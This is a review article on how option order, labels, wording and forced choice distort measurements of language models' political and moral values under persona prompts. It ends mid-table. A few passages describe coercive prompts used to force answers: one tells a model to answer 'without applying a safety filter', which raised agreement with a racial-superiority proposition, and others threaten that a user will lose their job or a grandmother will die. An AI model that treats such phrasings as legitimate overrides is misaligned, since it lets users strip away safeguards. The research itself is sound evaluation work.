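# Prompt-format sensitivity as a baseline for judging persona effects on language model values

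## Personas, formats and the idea of a noise floor

Researchers measure which values a large language model expresses by asking it about politics, morality and religion. They usually borrow a method from survey research, giving the model a fixed set of questions or a long series of choices between two options and scoring its answers. Giving the model a persona, such as by telling it to answer as a Marxist, changes its scores, but so can reordering the options or rewording the questions. This dependence on order, labels and wording is called prompt-format sensitivity. It provides a baseline for research on personas, because a persona has changed a model's measured values only if the answers move further than a change of format alone would move them.

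Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire that places respondents on an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and on a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. On the economic scale, the model scored −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 as a believer in laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. Translating the propositions often shifted the scores of the models in the study by about 0.5 to 0.8 of a point. That is small compared with the laissez-faire persona's effect of almost ten points, but not compared with the effect of a centrist persona, which left the larger models fairly close to their scores without one.

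Rewording a prompt can reverse a model's answer to a single question. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". If the "view" prompt had also told the model to be a liberal, a researcher would probably have attributed the change to the persona.

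### What counts as a persona and what counts as format

A persona prompt is text that tells a model who to be. It goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, or directly before the question. It can be very short. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) used "You are a/n" followed by an identity, such as a CFO or an advocate from an environmental NGO, and then gave the model a German survey of environmental attitudes. The study compared the answers with those the model gave with no role and as a "helpful assistant", a control persona that should leave its values unchanged. The persona prompts in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) are each a paragraph long. Their "evil" persona is a man named Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, and their slacker wants whichever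 task takes the least effort.

The persona effect is the difference between a model's answers with and without a persona prompt, or under two different persona prompts. A user's self-description ("I am a CFO") is a different manipulation. Kunkel and colleagues test it separately, as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to believe.

Format is everything in a prompt that can change without changing the question itself, including the order of the options, their labels, the wording and the instructions on how to answer. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) label the same five answers 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e or x1 to x5. Debevc and colleagues also vary whether the options come before or after the question, and they run their main multiple-choice experiment in 14 languages.

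The wording of the persona prompt is also part of the format, provided that the person it describes stays the same, which is hard to guarantee. One of Schwager and colleagues' personas, a 28-year-old called Antonia Crockett, sometimes puts off her financial reviews. In one of the four rewordings, she has "financial struggles" and carries "the heavy weight of economic pressure". That arguably describes a different, poorer woman. Schwager and colleagues concede that nobody can exhaustively verify that rewordings are equivalent.

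Debevc and colleagues have a similar case among their introductory texts, one of which tells the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the test where models first wrote a free answer, this line raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-step scale. Debevc and colleagues treat the line as a change of wording, but it could also be considered a new request. The classification matters because the variants that a researcher counts as format partly determine the noise floor, which is the variation in measured values that remains when only the format or the random sampling changes.

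### Sampling, format and persona as sources of variation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable continuation, and at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. A prompt therefore fixes a distribution of answers rather than a single answer. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes this point about creative work, and it also holds for surveys.

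So when two answers differ, there are three candidate causes. Sampling variation arises when the same prompt runs twice and the random draw comes out differently. Format variation arises when the order, labels or wording change. Persona variation arises when the prompt names a different person. Debevc and colleagues separate sampling from format with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

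Var[C] = E_s[ Var(C | s) ] + Var_s( E[C | s] )

Here C is the model's position on one scale of the compass, and s is one complete way of setting up the prompt. E_s[Var(C | s)] is the spread of answers at a fixed prompt, averaged over all the prompts. Var_s(E[C | s]) is the spread of the average answer from one prompt to another. They apply the split within each persona, so it excludes the persona effect, which is the distance between the personas' average positions.

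The identity shows why repeating a prompt is not enough. Running one prompt a thousand times holds s constant, so it improves the estimate of the spread at that prompt but gives no information about the spread between prompts.

Repeating one prompt can show no noise in a model's answers even when rewording the prompt changes them. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten items from international values surveys, first running one prompt ten times and then running 30 versions of the system prompt. Every version told the model that it was a human being of some kind, but the versions differed in tone and in phrases such as "average person" or "typical individual". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical answers in all ten repeats on every item. This was partly because Nguyen and Ahmad ran it at deterministic settings, and they treat the resulting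 zero variation as a lower bound. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, scored from 1 to 10, the model's answer differed from its answer under the reference version in 25 of the other 29 versions. Most of these changes must have been modest, since the standard deviation across versions was 1.23 points.

Temperature 0, which many studies choose for reproducibility, makes this problem worse. If a model puts 51% on "agree" and 49% on "disagree", at temperature 0 it answers "agree" every time, and a rewording that shifts two percentage points to "disagree" flips every answer. The uncertainty then appears as differences between wordings instead of between repeats. Debevc and colleagues saw this pattern in their four largest models. Lower temperatures reduced the spread at a fixed prompt and raised the sensitivity to small prompt changes, while the total stayed roughly flat.

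Format does not always matter much. *Stable Personas* (2026) scored how strongly models expressed an assigned persona. In the models' self-reports, the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance, prompt wording for 0.5%, and differences between repeated conversations for 6.8%. But these shares depend on the experimental conditions. The persona's share grows as the personas become more different from each other, so the 92% figure does not carry over to a set of more similar personas.

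The noise floor can also differ between personas. Under the Marxist persona, Gemma 3 12B varied less across prompt set-ups (a standard deviation of about 0.49 points) than it did without a persona. In the study of creative tasks, by contrast, a persona prompt widened the spread of outputs. A researcher who measures noise only in the default condition may therefore overestimate it for one persona and underestimate it for another.

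In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree under conditions that should not matter. Reliability is always relative to a particular change in those conditions. A model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass Test would be perfectly reliable across repeats. With "strongly disagree" listed first, it would score 4.36 points towards authoritarian on the social scale every time, solely because of the order of the options. Nguyen and Ahmad give the usual caution that reliability is necessary for validity, meaning that an instrument measures what it claims to measure, but does not establish it.

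*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind survey-based work on models' cultural values: stability, that the measured values belong to the model rather than the design of the evaluation; extrapolability, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others; and steerability, that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given perspective. Research on persona effects needs both stability and steerability. An experiment that varies only the persona cannot separate a persona effect from an accompanying format effect. As Schwager and colleagues point out, an experiment that varies only the format shows that option labels have influence, but provides no persona effect to compare that influence with. A crossed design, which runs every persona under every format, addresses both problems.

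### Rating scales and choices between pairs

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires with rating scales. Respondents pick a level of agreement with each statement, and a scoring rule turns their answers into one or two numbers. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions with four options each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed its hidden scoring rule and found that only 18 propositions count towards the economic scale. Changing one of those answers from one extreme to the other shifts the score by 1.11 points on average, which is more than the typical language effect of 0.5 to 0.8 points.

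Rating scales combine the direction of an answer with its strength. When Gemma 3 27B was given the centrist persona, the share of economic propositions it answered "strongly" fell from 0.61 to 0.21, but the share on which its answers leaned left fell only from 0.71 to 0.64. A score can therefore move closer to the centre mostly because the answers are milder, with little change in their direction.

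The other instrument uses choices between pairs instead of a scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two states of the world, label them A and B, ask the model which it would prefer, and accept only a letter as the answer. This forced choice gives the model no way to be neutral or to decline. Their 500 outcomes range from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They present each pair in both orders and pool the answers. Gilg and colleagues adapt the method to tasks, offering the model two at a time and letting it choose which to carry out.

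From many such choices one can fit an elicited utility to each outcome, a number chosen so that the numbers together predict the model's choices between pairs. Both groups use a Thurstonian model for this, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ², because real choices are not perfectly consistent. The model prefers x to y whenever a draw from x's distribution exceeds a draw from y's. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ_x − μ_y and variance σ_x² + σ_y². The probability that the difference is positive is

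P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take two outcomes whose means lie one unit apart, both with variance 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. The model should choose x roughly three times out of four. With the means two units apart the figure would be 0.92.

Adding 5 to every mean does not change the differences between them, so the probabilities stay the same. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor cancels. The choices therefore determine the utilities only up to scale and origin, so a utility of 3 under one persona and 5 under another does not mean that the second persona values the outcome more.

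For this reason, studies compare two sets of utilities by correlation, which ignores scale and origin. Gilg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.146 between the utilities of Gemma 3 27B in its default state and under the evil persona. Under a control persona, "You are a helpful assistant", the correlation with the default was 0.975 on a sample of 200 tasks. Even when preferences should be the same, two measurements of them correlate at slightly less than 1, so every comparison between personas needs a figure like this as its baseline.

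Correlation can miss a loss of decisiveness, though. If a persona halved the gaps between all the means and left the variances unchanged, the probability of the choice in the example above would fall from 76% to 64%, but the correlation would still be exactly 1.

### Whose preferences the numbers describe

Mazeika and colleagues treat coherent choices by a model as evidence that it has a value system. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the preferences may belong to the persona instead. They connect this to the question of what can be a welfare subject, meaning something whose life can go well or badly in a way that matters morally. A welfare subject seems to need broadly consistent preferences. If a model prefers harmless tasks by default and harmful ones as Damien Kross, the model as a whole lacks such preferences, though each persona might still have them. Gilg and colleagues conclude that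 personas are more likely than models to be welfare subjects, but they do not claim that either has experiences.

The argument works only if persona shifts exceed measurement error and each persona's preferences stay stable when only the format changes. If swapping the option labels changed the utilities as much as the evil persona does, each persona's preferences would be as inconsistent as the model's, and the argument would count against both the personas and the model.

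## Questionnaire experiments that change only order, labels or wording

Early studies of political bias usually gave a language model the Political Compass Test with one prompt and reported the result as the model's position. In an early 2024 review, Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had used the test this way, only three of which had tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. In one of the three, Hartmann and colleagues ran five variants of the test on GPT-3.5. The model came out left and libertarian every time, but much more centrist when the propositions were negated.

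### Rewording the question on the Political Compass Test

Röttger and colleagues varied the question that introduces each of the 62 propositions and kept the propositions, the options and the answer instructions constant. They wrote ten versions of the question with nearly the same meaning, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". They ran every version at temperature 0 on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that most often gave a valid answer when required to choose an option.

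Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions. The economic score comes first, then the social score, on which negative values are libertarian. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. Each model moved about three points in a straight line across the compass.

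Röttger and colleagues note that this is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. But the chart places them less than about three points apart on scales that each span 20, so the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. Three points is also far less than the 14 that separated the Marxist and laissez-faire personas in Gemma 3 12B, though it is enough to hide the effect of a centrist persona.

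Of the two wordings quoted for each model, "perceives" gave Mistral the more left-wing score but GPT-3.5 the less left-wing one. A researcher therefore cannot measure a wording's effect on one model and subtract it from another model's scores.

Across ten wordings, Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 on 23. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording, so the experiment shows roughly where they stood but not their precise coordinates. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models behaved like a single stable persona on some propositions, while on others each prompt seemed to draw from a wider distribution of opinions.

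### Reversing the answer scale in opinion surveys

Khan and colleagues changed how the answers appeared while keeping the questions the same. From a collection of international opinion surveys, they chose 180 questions that had four-point scales and complete data from 15 countries. They gave these to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at temperature 0. The scale ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way round, and the model had to reply either with a number alone or with the full text of an option. All five models changed a significant share of their answers.

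To measure the size of these changes, Khan and colleagues rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and computed

effect = | w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂ |

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average answers under the two formats and w₁ and w₂ are each format's share of the data. If the shares are equal, the effect is half the gap between the two averages. The effects often exceeded 0.114, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. An effect of 0.114 corresponds to a gap of about 0.23 between the two averages, or roughly two thirds of a step on a four-point scale.

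This comparison shows that changing the format can shift a model's answers enough to make it look closer to a different country, but not that format matters more than a persona. The 0.114 figure describes differences between national averages, which are much smaller than differences between people. For example, if half the people in each of two countries strongly agree with a statement and the other half strongly disagree, the two averages are identical despite the disagreement within each country. A persona prompt usually describes one person with particular views, and the resulting change in a model's answers need not be similar in size to the differences between countries.

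Khan and colleagues tried to steer the models by prompting them to answer as people from each of the 15 countries would. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. The differences between countries were therefore a poor guide to how the prompted models would answer.

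*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports order effects in Phi-3-mini, a small model with about 3.5 billion parameters, when it answered under personas describing demographic groups. Reversing the response scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1, and in every group the shift was towards options later in the list. Fine-tuning the model on each group instead of using persona prompts produced similar order effects, which suggests that they came from the underlying model. Subtracting one persona's answers from another's cancels any order effect that is the same under both, so an order effect distorts the persona effect only when its size differs between them.

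### Separating a preferred answer from a preferred label

A model that chooses "A. Yes" may favour the answer "yes" or the letter A, and a single prompt cannot separate the two. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) adapted a standard remedy from survey research. They asked each question with the answers in every possible order, kept the labels in alphabetical order, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. Averaging these probabilities by content gives the adjusted response, which shows how much the model favours "yes" wherever it appears, while averaging them by label shows how often the model picks A whatever A stands for.

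A model with no preference between labels would pick A with an average probability of 1/k on a question with k options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define A-bias as the deviation from that value:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

The table applies the method to three invented models answering a yes-or-no question.

| Model | P(yes) when "yes" is A | P(yes) when "yes" is B | Adjusted P(yes) | Average P(A) | A-bias |
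|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer "yes" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Favours the letter A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Favours both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With "yes" listed first, the first two models look identical.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the method to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, did not reduce it. A always came first in these prompts, so the measured bias combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the top position. A separate test that moved the letter A to other positions still found a substantial preference for the letter.

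Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over the answer options, using normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even spread and 0 when all the probability is on one option. After adjustment, models without instruction tuning scored close to 1 on every question, whatever their size. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers still did not resemble those of the US population. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

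Most of these questions ask for facts about a respondent, such as sex or health insurance. A model without a persona has no such facts to report, so an even split is not obviously wrong. The near-even answers alone are therefore weak evidence about political or moral values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also analyzed about 1,500 US and 2,300 international opinion questions, but mainly to see which human groups the models resembled.

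Debevc and colleagues used a variant of the method in their work on the Political Compass Test. They reversed the order of the answers, the order of the labels, both or neither, and averaged the scores over the four versions. With this design, a model that guesses at random, always chooses the first option or always chooses the same letter scores (0, 0), which looks like a centrist position on a chart. Their smallest model, with one billion parameters, scored exactly as the design predicts for a model that ignores the content of the propositions, under every persona and on both scales.

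Permutation removes only preferences for positions and labels, not the effects of rewording. A model that agrees with every statement does so in any order and can still end up near an edge of the compass.

### How totals can hold when single answers change

Two well-known studies from 2023 reported that their main conclusions held when the answer options were reordered. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of demographic groups in the United States, and Durmus and colleagues compared them with those of national populations around the world. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports a similar result for wording. Smaller models sometimes switched between voting for and against a parliamentary motion when the prompt changed, but each model's agreement with the parties and its ideological position stayed consistent.

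To see how this can happen, suppose that a model gives the left-wing answer to each of 62 questions with probability 0.7, and that each wording is an independent draw. Two wordings then produce opposite answers to a given question with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the answers differ on about 26 questions. But the share of left-wing answers has a standard deviation of only √(0.7 × 0.3 / 62), or about 0.06. Almost every wording would therefore give a share between 0.58 and 0.82, which would make the model look left-wing.

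The answers most likely to change are those on which the model has only a weak preference. A training experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, is consistent with this. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers, then tried to change the resulting answers with five interventions, three applied while the model answered and two that changed its weights. Among versions trained in two stages, those that stayed neutral throughout changed between 7% and 58% of their answers, depending on the intervention, while those that leaned Republican at both stages changed between 0% and 20%. This support is indirect, because the interventions are stronger than a change of format and a version that is neutral overall could still have strong preferences on single questions.

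The arithmetic also assumes that changes on different questions are independent. A preference for the first option violates this assumption because it pushes every answer the same way, and adding more questions does not reduce the effect. Whether the effect cancels out in the final score depends on the questionnaire. Always choosing "strongly disagree" on the Political Compass Test leaves the economic score at 0.0, because disagreement is left-wing on some propositions and right-wing on others. The social propositions are less balanced, so the same answers make a model look authoritarian.

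A conclusion can also survive reordering because it depends little on the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, both before and after adjustment. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that raw models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Within their categories, these groups had the most evenly spread answers. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread answers. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the groups' own answers, which reordering the options for the model does not change. Many differences between models, however, disappeared after adjustment.

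Persona studies that report a total score therefore need to measure how much that total varies when only the prompt format changes. Counting how many individual answers change with the wording would overstate the noise in the total, unless the changes all go in the same direction.

### Evidence from newer models

Several studies from 2026 repeat these tests on newer models, with mixed results. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared factual questions with questions about opinions and values, using Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at temperature 0. For each question and type of change, they calculated the share of variants that produced the model's most common answer, so a score of 1 means that the answer never changed.

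| Type of change | Factual questions | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Rewritten instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Across all the types of change that Kamal and colleagues tested, models were less consistent on opinions than on facts, averaging 0.787 against 0.849. Synonyms barely affected that gap, while layout affected it a lot. The figures for option order should be read with caution. The lowest possible score on a question with four options is 0.25, so a score of 0.328 would mean that order determined the answers almost completely. The factual score is also surprisingly low for multiple-choice questions with a fixed correct answer. Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct option through the reordering when there was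 one, but they do not explain how they matched answers on opinion questions. If they compared option letters on those questions, even a model that always chose the same answer would score badly.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) report higher consistency in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether advice to a user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic values, and its answers were 92.27% consistent across versions of the prompt. The three-way scale probably helped, since it has no degrees of agreement to switch between. The parliamentary study found both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 highly stable under rewording, although GPT-3.5 had contradicted itself on more than a third of the propositions in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Those two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but stability evidently depends on the questionnaire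 as well as the model.

The broadest comparison of models of different strength concerns personality and attitudes to risk. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2, in April and May 2026. They used the fact that personality questionnaires contain pairs of opposed statements. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who agrees with both has a response bias, meaning a tendency towards one end of the scale regardless of content. Their model of an answer is

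x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for statements that express the trait and −1 for statements that express its opposite. Averaging over many statements removes most of the noise. Half the difference between the two averages then gives the trait's distance from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus m, gives the bias.

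Suppose a model answers 4 to every statement about anxiety on a scale from 1 to 5. The half-difference is 0, so its trait lies at the midpoint, and its bias is 4 − 3 = 1. A questionnaire containing only statements like "I worry about things" would give it an anxiety score of 4. One containing only statements like "I keep my cool" would give it a score of 2 once the scale is reversed.

Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models on the five main personality traits to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The share for models is so high partly because the models barely differed in their traits. A persona that strongly changed a trait would increase the variation due to traits, but Meyer and colleagues tested only models in their default state.

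Stronger models were less biased, but more biased than people. On an index of bias across personality and risk questionnaires, the 46 open-weight models averaged 0.48, the ten proprietary models averaged 0.23, and the average human scored 0.09. Among the open-weight models, bias fell only slightly with size, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still produced noticeably different profiles depending on which set of statements Meyer and colleagues used. The study did not test political questions, but Nguyen and Ahmad found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer about homosexuality changed under most versions of the system prompt, which suggests that recent models' answers to such questions are also sensitive to the prompt. These results may not apply to the stronger models released since.

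Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, instead tested whether models keep the same order when the test changes. Their benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible choices, such as one that favours obedience and one that favours autonomy. The scenarios differ in theme and in the model's role, which ranges from giving advice to judging someone's behaviour. They gave the benchmark to 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tested eleven of the models in Russian and at a second temperature.

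Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (which equals 1 when every ranking is identical), was above chance for all four factors, even though the scores changed considerably. The average share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.573 when the model acted for a user and 0.797 when it judged someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role. The ranks of models in the middle were less stable, and one Russian model, T-lite, moved from 19th to 4th on one scale.

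GYROval provides less evidence about format than these results might suggest, because changing the role or theme also changes the scenarios, and so the question itself. Didenko and colleagues did not reword the prompts. They kept the options in a fixed order after a pilot test found no substantial order effect, but they did not keep the details of that test. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically, the secular or emancipative choice came second. A model biased towards the second option would therefore score higher in every role, theme and language, which would make its rank look more stable.

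### Order and wording effects in people

People's answers also depend on the order of questions. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents were asked about Clinton first, and 50% of them said he was. Among those asked about Gore first, 57% said Clinton was. Gore's rating fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came second. Gore therefore led Clinton by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second.

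The order of answer options also affects people, who tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, according to survey research summarised by Didenko and colleagues. The pattern varies between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for the letter A wherever it appeared, while Phi-3-mini favoured later options. Kang cites a larger study in which Rupprecht and colleagues gave 18 models questions from the World Values Survey and found that almost all of them favoured later options.

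Röttger and colleagues argue that models are far more sensitive to wording than people are, but they did not test their ten versions on people. A fair comparison would also be difficult, because a poll measures what share of a population gives each answer, while a model at temperature 0 can only keep its answer or reverse it. In the Clinton question, that share moved by seven points. Reading the model's probabilities instead of its chosen answer would reveal a similar shift, such as from 50% to 57%, but may not fully solve the problem.

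Kang asked Qwen3-4B, a small model released in 2025, pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders, keeping its first answer in the conversation, to test for a regularity found in people. In the Gallup poll, the probability that a respondent gave different answers about the two men was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other, although the ratings themselves moved by up to eight points. The two probabilities were also nearly equal across 72 sets of human data.

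The test was not very informative for Qwen3-4B because the model's answers were too extreme. Its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 on 17 of 18 pairs when Kang asked directly, and on 7 of 8 pairs when the prompt told it to be a survey respondent, so they added little information beyond the chosen answers. The survey-respondent prompt also did not produce the spread of opinion that a survey of people would find. Swapping the labels for "yes" and "no" changed several of the results.

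## Forced choice, neutral options and open-ended answers

Reordering or relabelling the options leaves a model with the same answers to choose from, but other format changes alter which answers it can give. A prompt can require one of four levels of agreement, add a "no preference" option, or ask for an essay. Such changes can change results substantially, but it is less clear that the differences count as noise.

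### Making a model pick an option

The Political Compass Test can be scored only if every proposition gets a definite answer. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed therefore used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. To see what such prompts change, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 propositions and the four options at temperature 0, without telling them to choose. Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and a small open model called Zephyr gave no valid answers. The other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, chose an option for 75.8% of the propositions.

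Only six of 100 sampled invalid answers were refusals. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides.

Röttger and colleagues then added four increasingly insistent instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of them. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, and Mistral always did. The rewording experiment on these two models used the instruction that said the user would lose their job. Its scores therefore describe how two unusually compliant models respond to that warning, and they don't cover GPT-4.

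Persona studies need to track the share of valid answers for the same reason. A model playing a Marxist is probably less likely than one without a persona to reply that an AI has no opinions. If the model answers all 62 propositions as a Marxist but only 40 without a persona, the two scores are based on different sets of questions, and part of the difference may come from the extra 22.

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to take a clear stance on each proposition in free text, for instance in a blog post or on a podcast. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human labels on 199 of 200 texts. Each condition used ten versions of the prompt. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed in most versions with listed options but disagreed in most versions in free text. Mistral did the same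 on 23. Neither model shifted from majority disagreement to majority agreement on any proposition.

Random noise would normally push answers in both directions, so the one-way movement suggests that models are biased towards agreeing when they choose from a list, towards disagreeing when they write, or both. The first bias would resemble the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in personality questionnaires. The second is also plausible, since 158 of the 200 hand-labelled texts disagreed with the proposition. About two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic propositions, and 70% of Mistral's, were also from left to right, and most changes on social propositions were towards libertarian positions.

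However, the free-text prompts differed in more than answer format. One begins "You decide to start a personal blog", which describes a person and so comes close to a persona prompt. A review by Didenko and colleagues reports mixed findings from other work on the same comparison. Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, while Kabir and colleagues found that cultural alignment effects grew stronger without closed options.

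### Adding a neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to estimate how GPT-4o trades lives in different countries against one another. They reported that it valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had contributed to this result. They gave GPT-4o every pairing of the 11 countries from that analysis, in both orders and three times each, at temperature 1. They used both a five-point scale with "No preference" as the midpoint and a four-point scale without it. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so every country scored 0.50, whereas its answers on the four-point scale produced a ranking of countries.

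This shows that the unequal ranking can depend on forcing a choice, but it does not directly test the original estimates. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility curves and used them to derive exchange rates, the number of lives in one country that the model would trade for one in another. Averaging ratings can also produce a ranking by chance. Each country's score averages 60 ratings, from ten opponents, two orders and three repeats. If GPT-4o had picked among the four ratings at random, the countries' scores would still have varied with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

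An indifferent model's forced choices are not necessarily random, though. The model may always pick "A", which cancels out when researchers pool both orders, or it may lean towards the same content every time. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found the second pattern in ten open-weight models on five tests of social bias. A typical question asks whether a school should hire Mary or James as a maths teacher and gives no information about either. The models sometimes claimed to be choosing at random, which would mean picking the same person about half the time after the two names swapped places. They did so more than 55% of the time in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and test. Such a lean can produce a stable ranking even if the model would answer "no preference" whenever it could.

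Marcuzzi and colleagues also added a third option, "Prefer not to answer", and measured the imbalance between the two sides in the remaining answers. They conclude that the option made little difference, but the imbalance changed by more than five percentage points in 23 of the 50 combinations. On BBQ, a test of ambiguous situations, models chose the neutral option between 80.5% and 99.7% of the time, and the imbalance shrank in nine of the ten combinations. On a test that asks whether a man or a woman is more likely to have made a toxic statement, the imbalance stayed about the same or grew in every model. A lean can therefore persist when a neutral option is available, but researchers have to check whether it does.

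Neutral answers are not necessarily more truthful than forced ones. A model that replies that it has no opinions may be repeating a phrase from its training and may still lean one way in its decisions. Some models also fail to abstain when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models could answer "none of the above" to selection problems. When no option was correct, GPT-5.2 gave that answer 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%. Neither gave it when a correct option existed. A low rate of neutral answers is therefore not enough to show that a model has a preference whenever it picks another option.

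### How dropping neutral answers changes a ranking

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the values that their decisions favour. For stated preferences, they asked which value should take priority in every pair drawn from 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which two actions support different values. Choosing an action counts as a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the other. This gives each model two rankings of the 16 values. Spearman's rank correlation between them is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

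In the expanded format, models could also answer that the two sides were equal or that it depended. They did so in 48.2% to 100% of the stated comparisons. Agreement between the rankings varied with where Mahajan and colleagues allowed these answers.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
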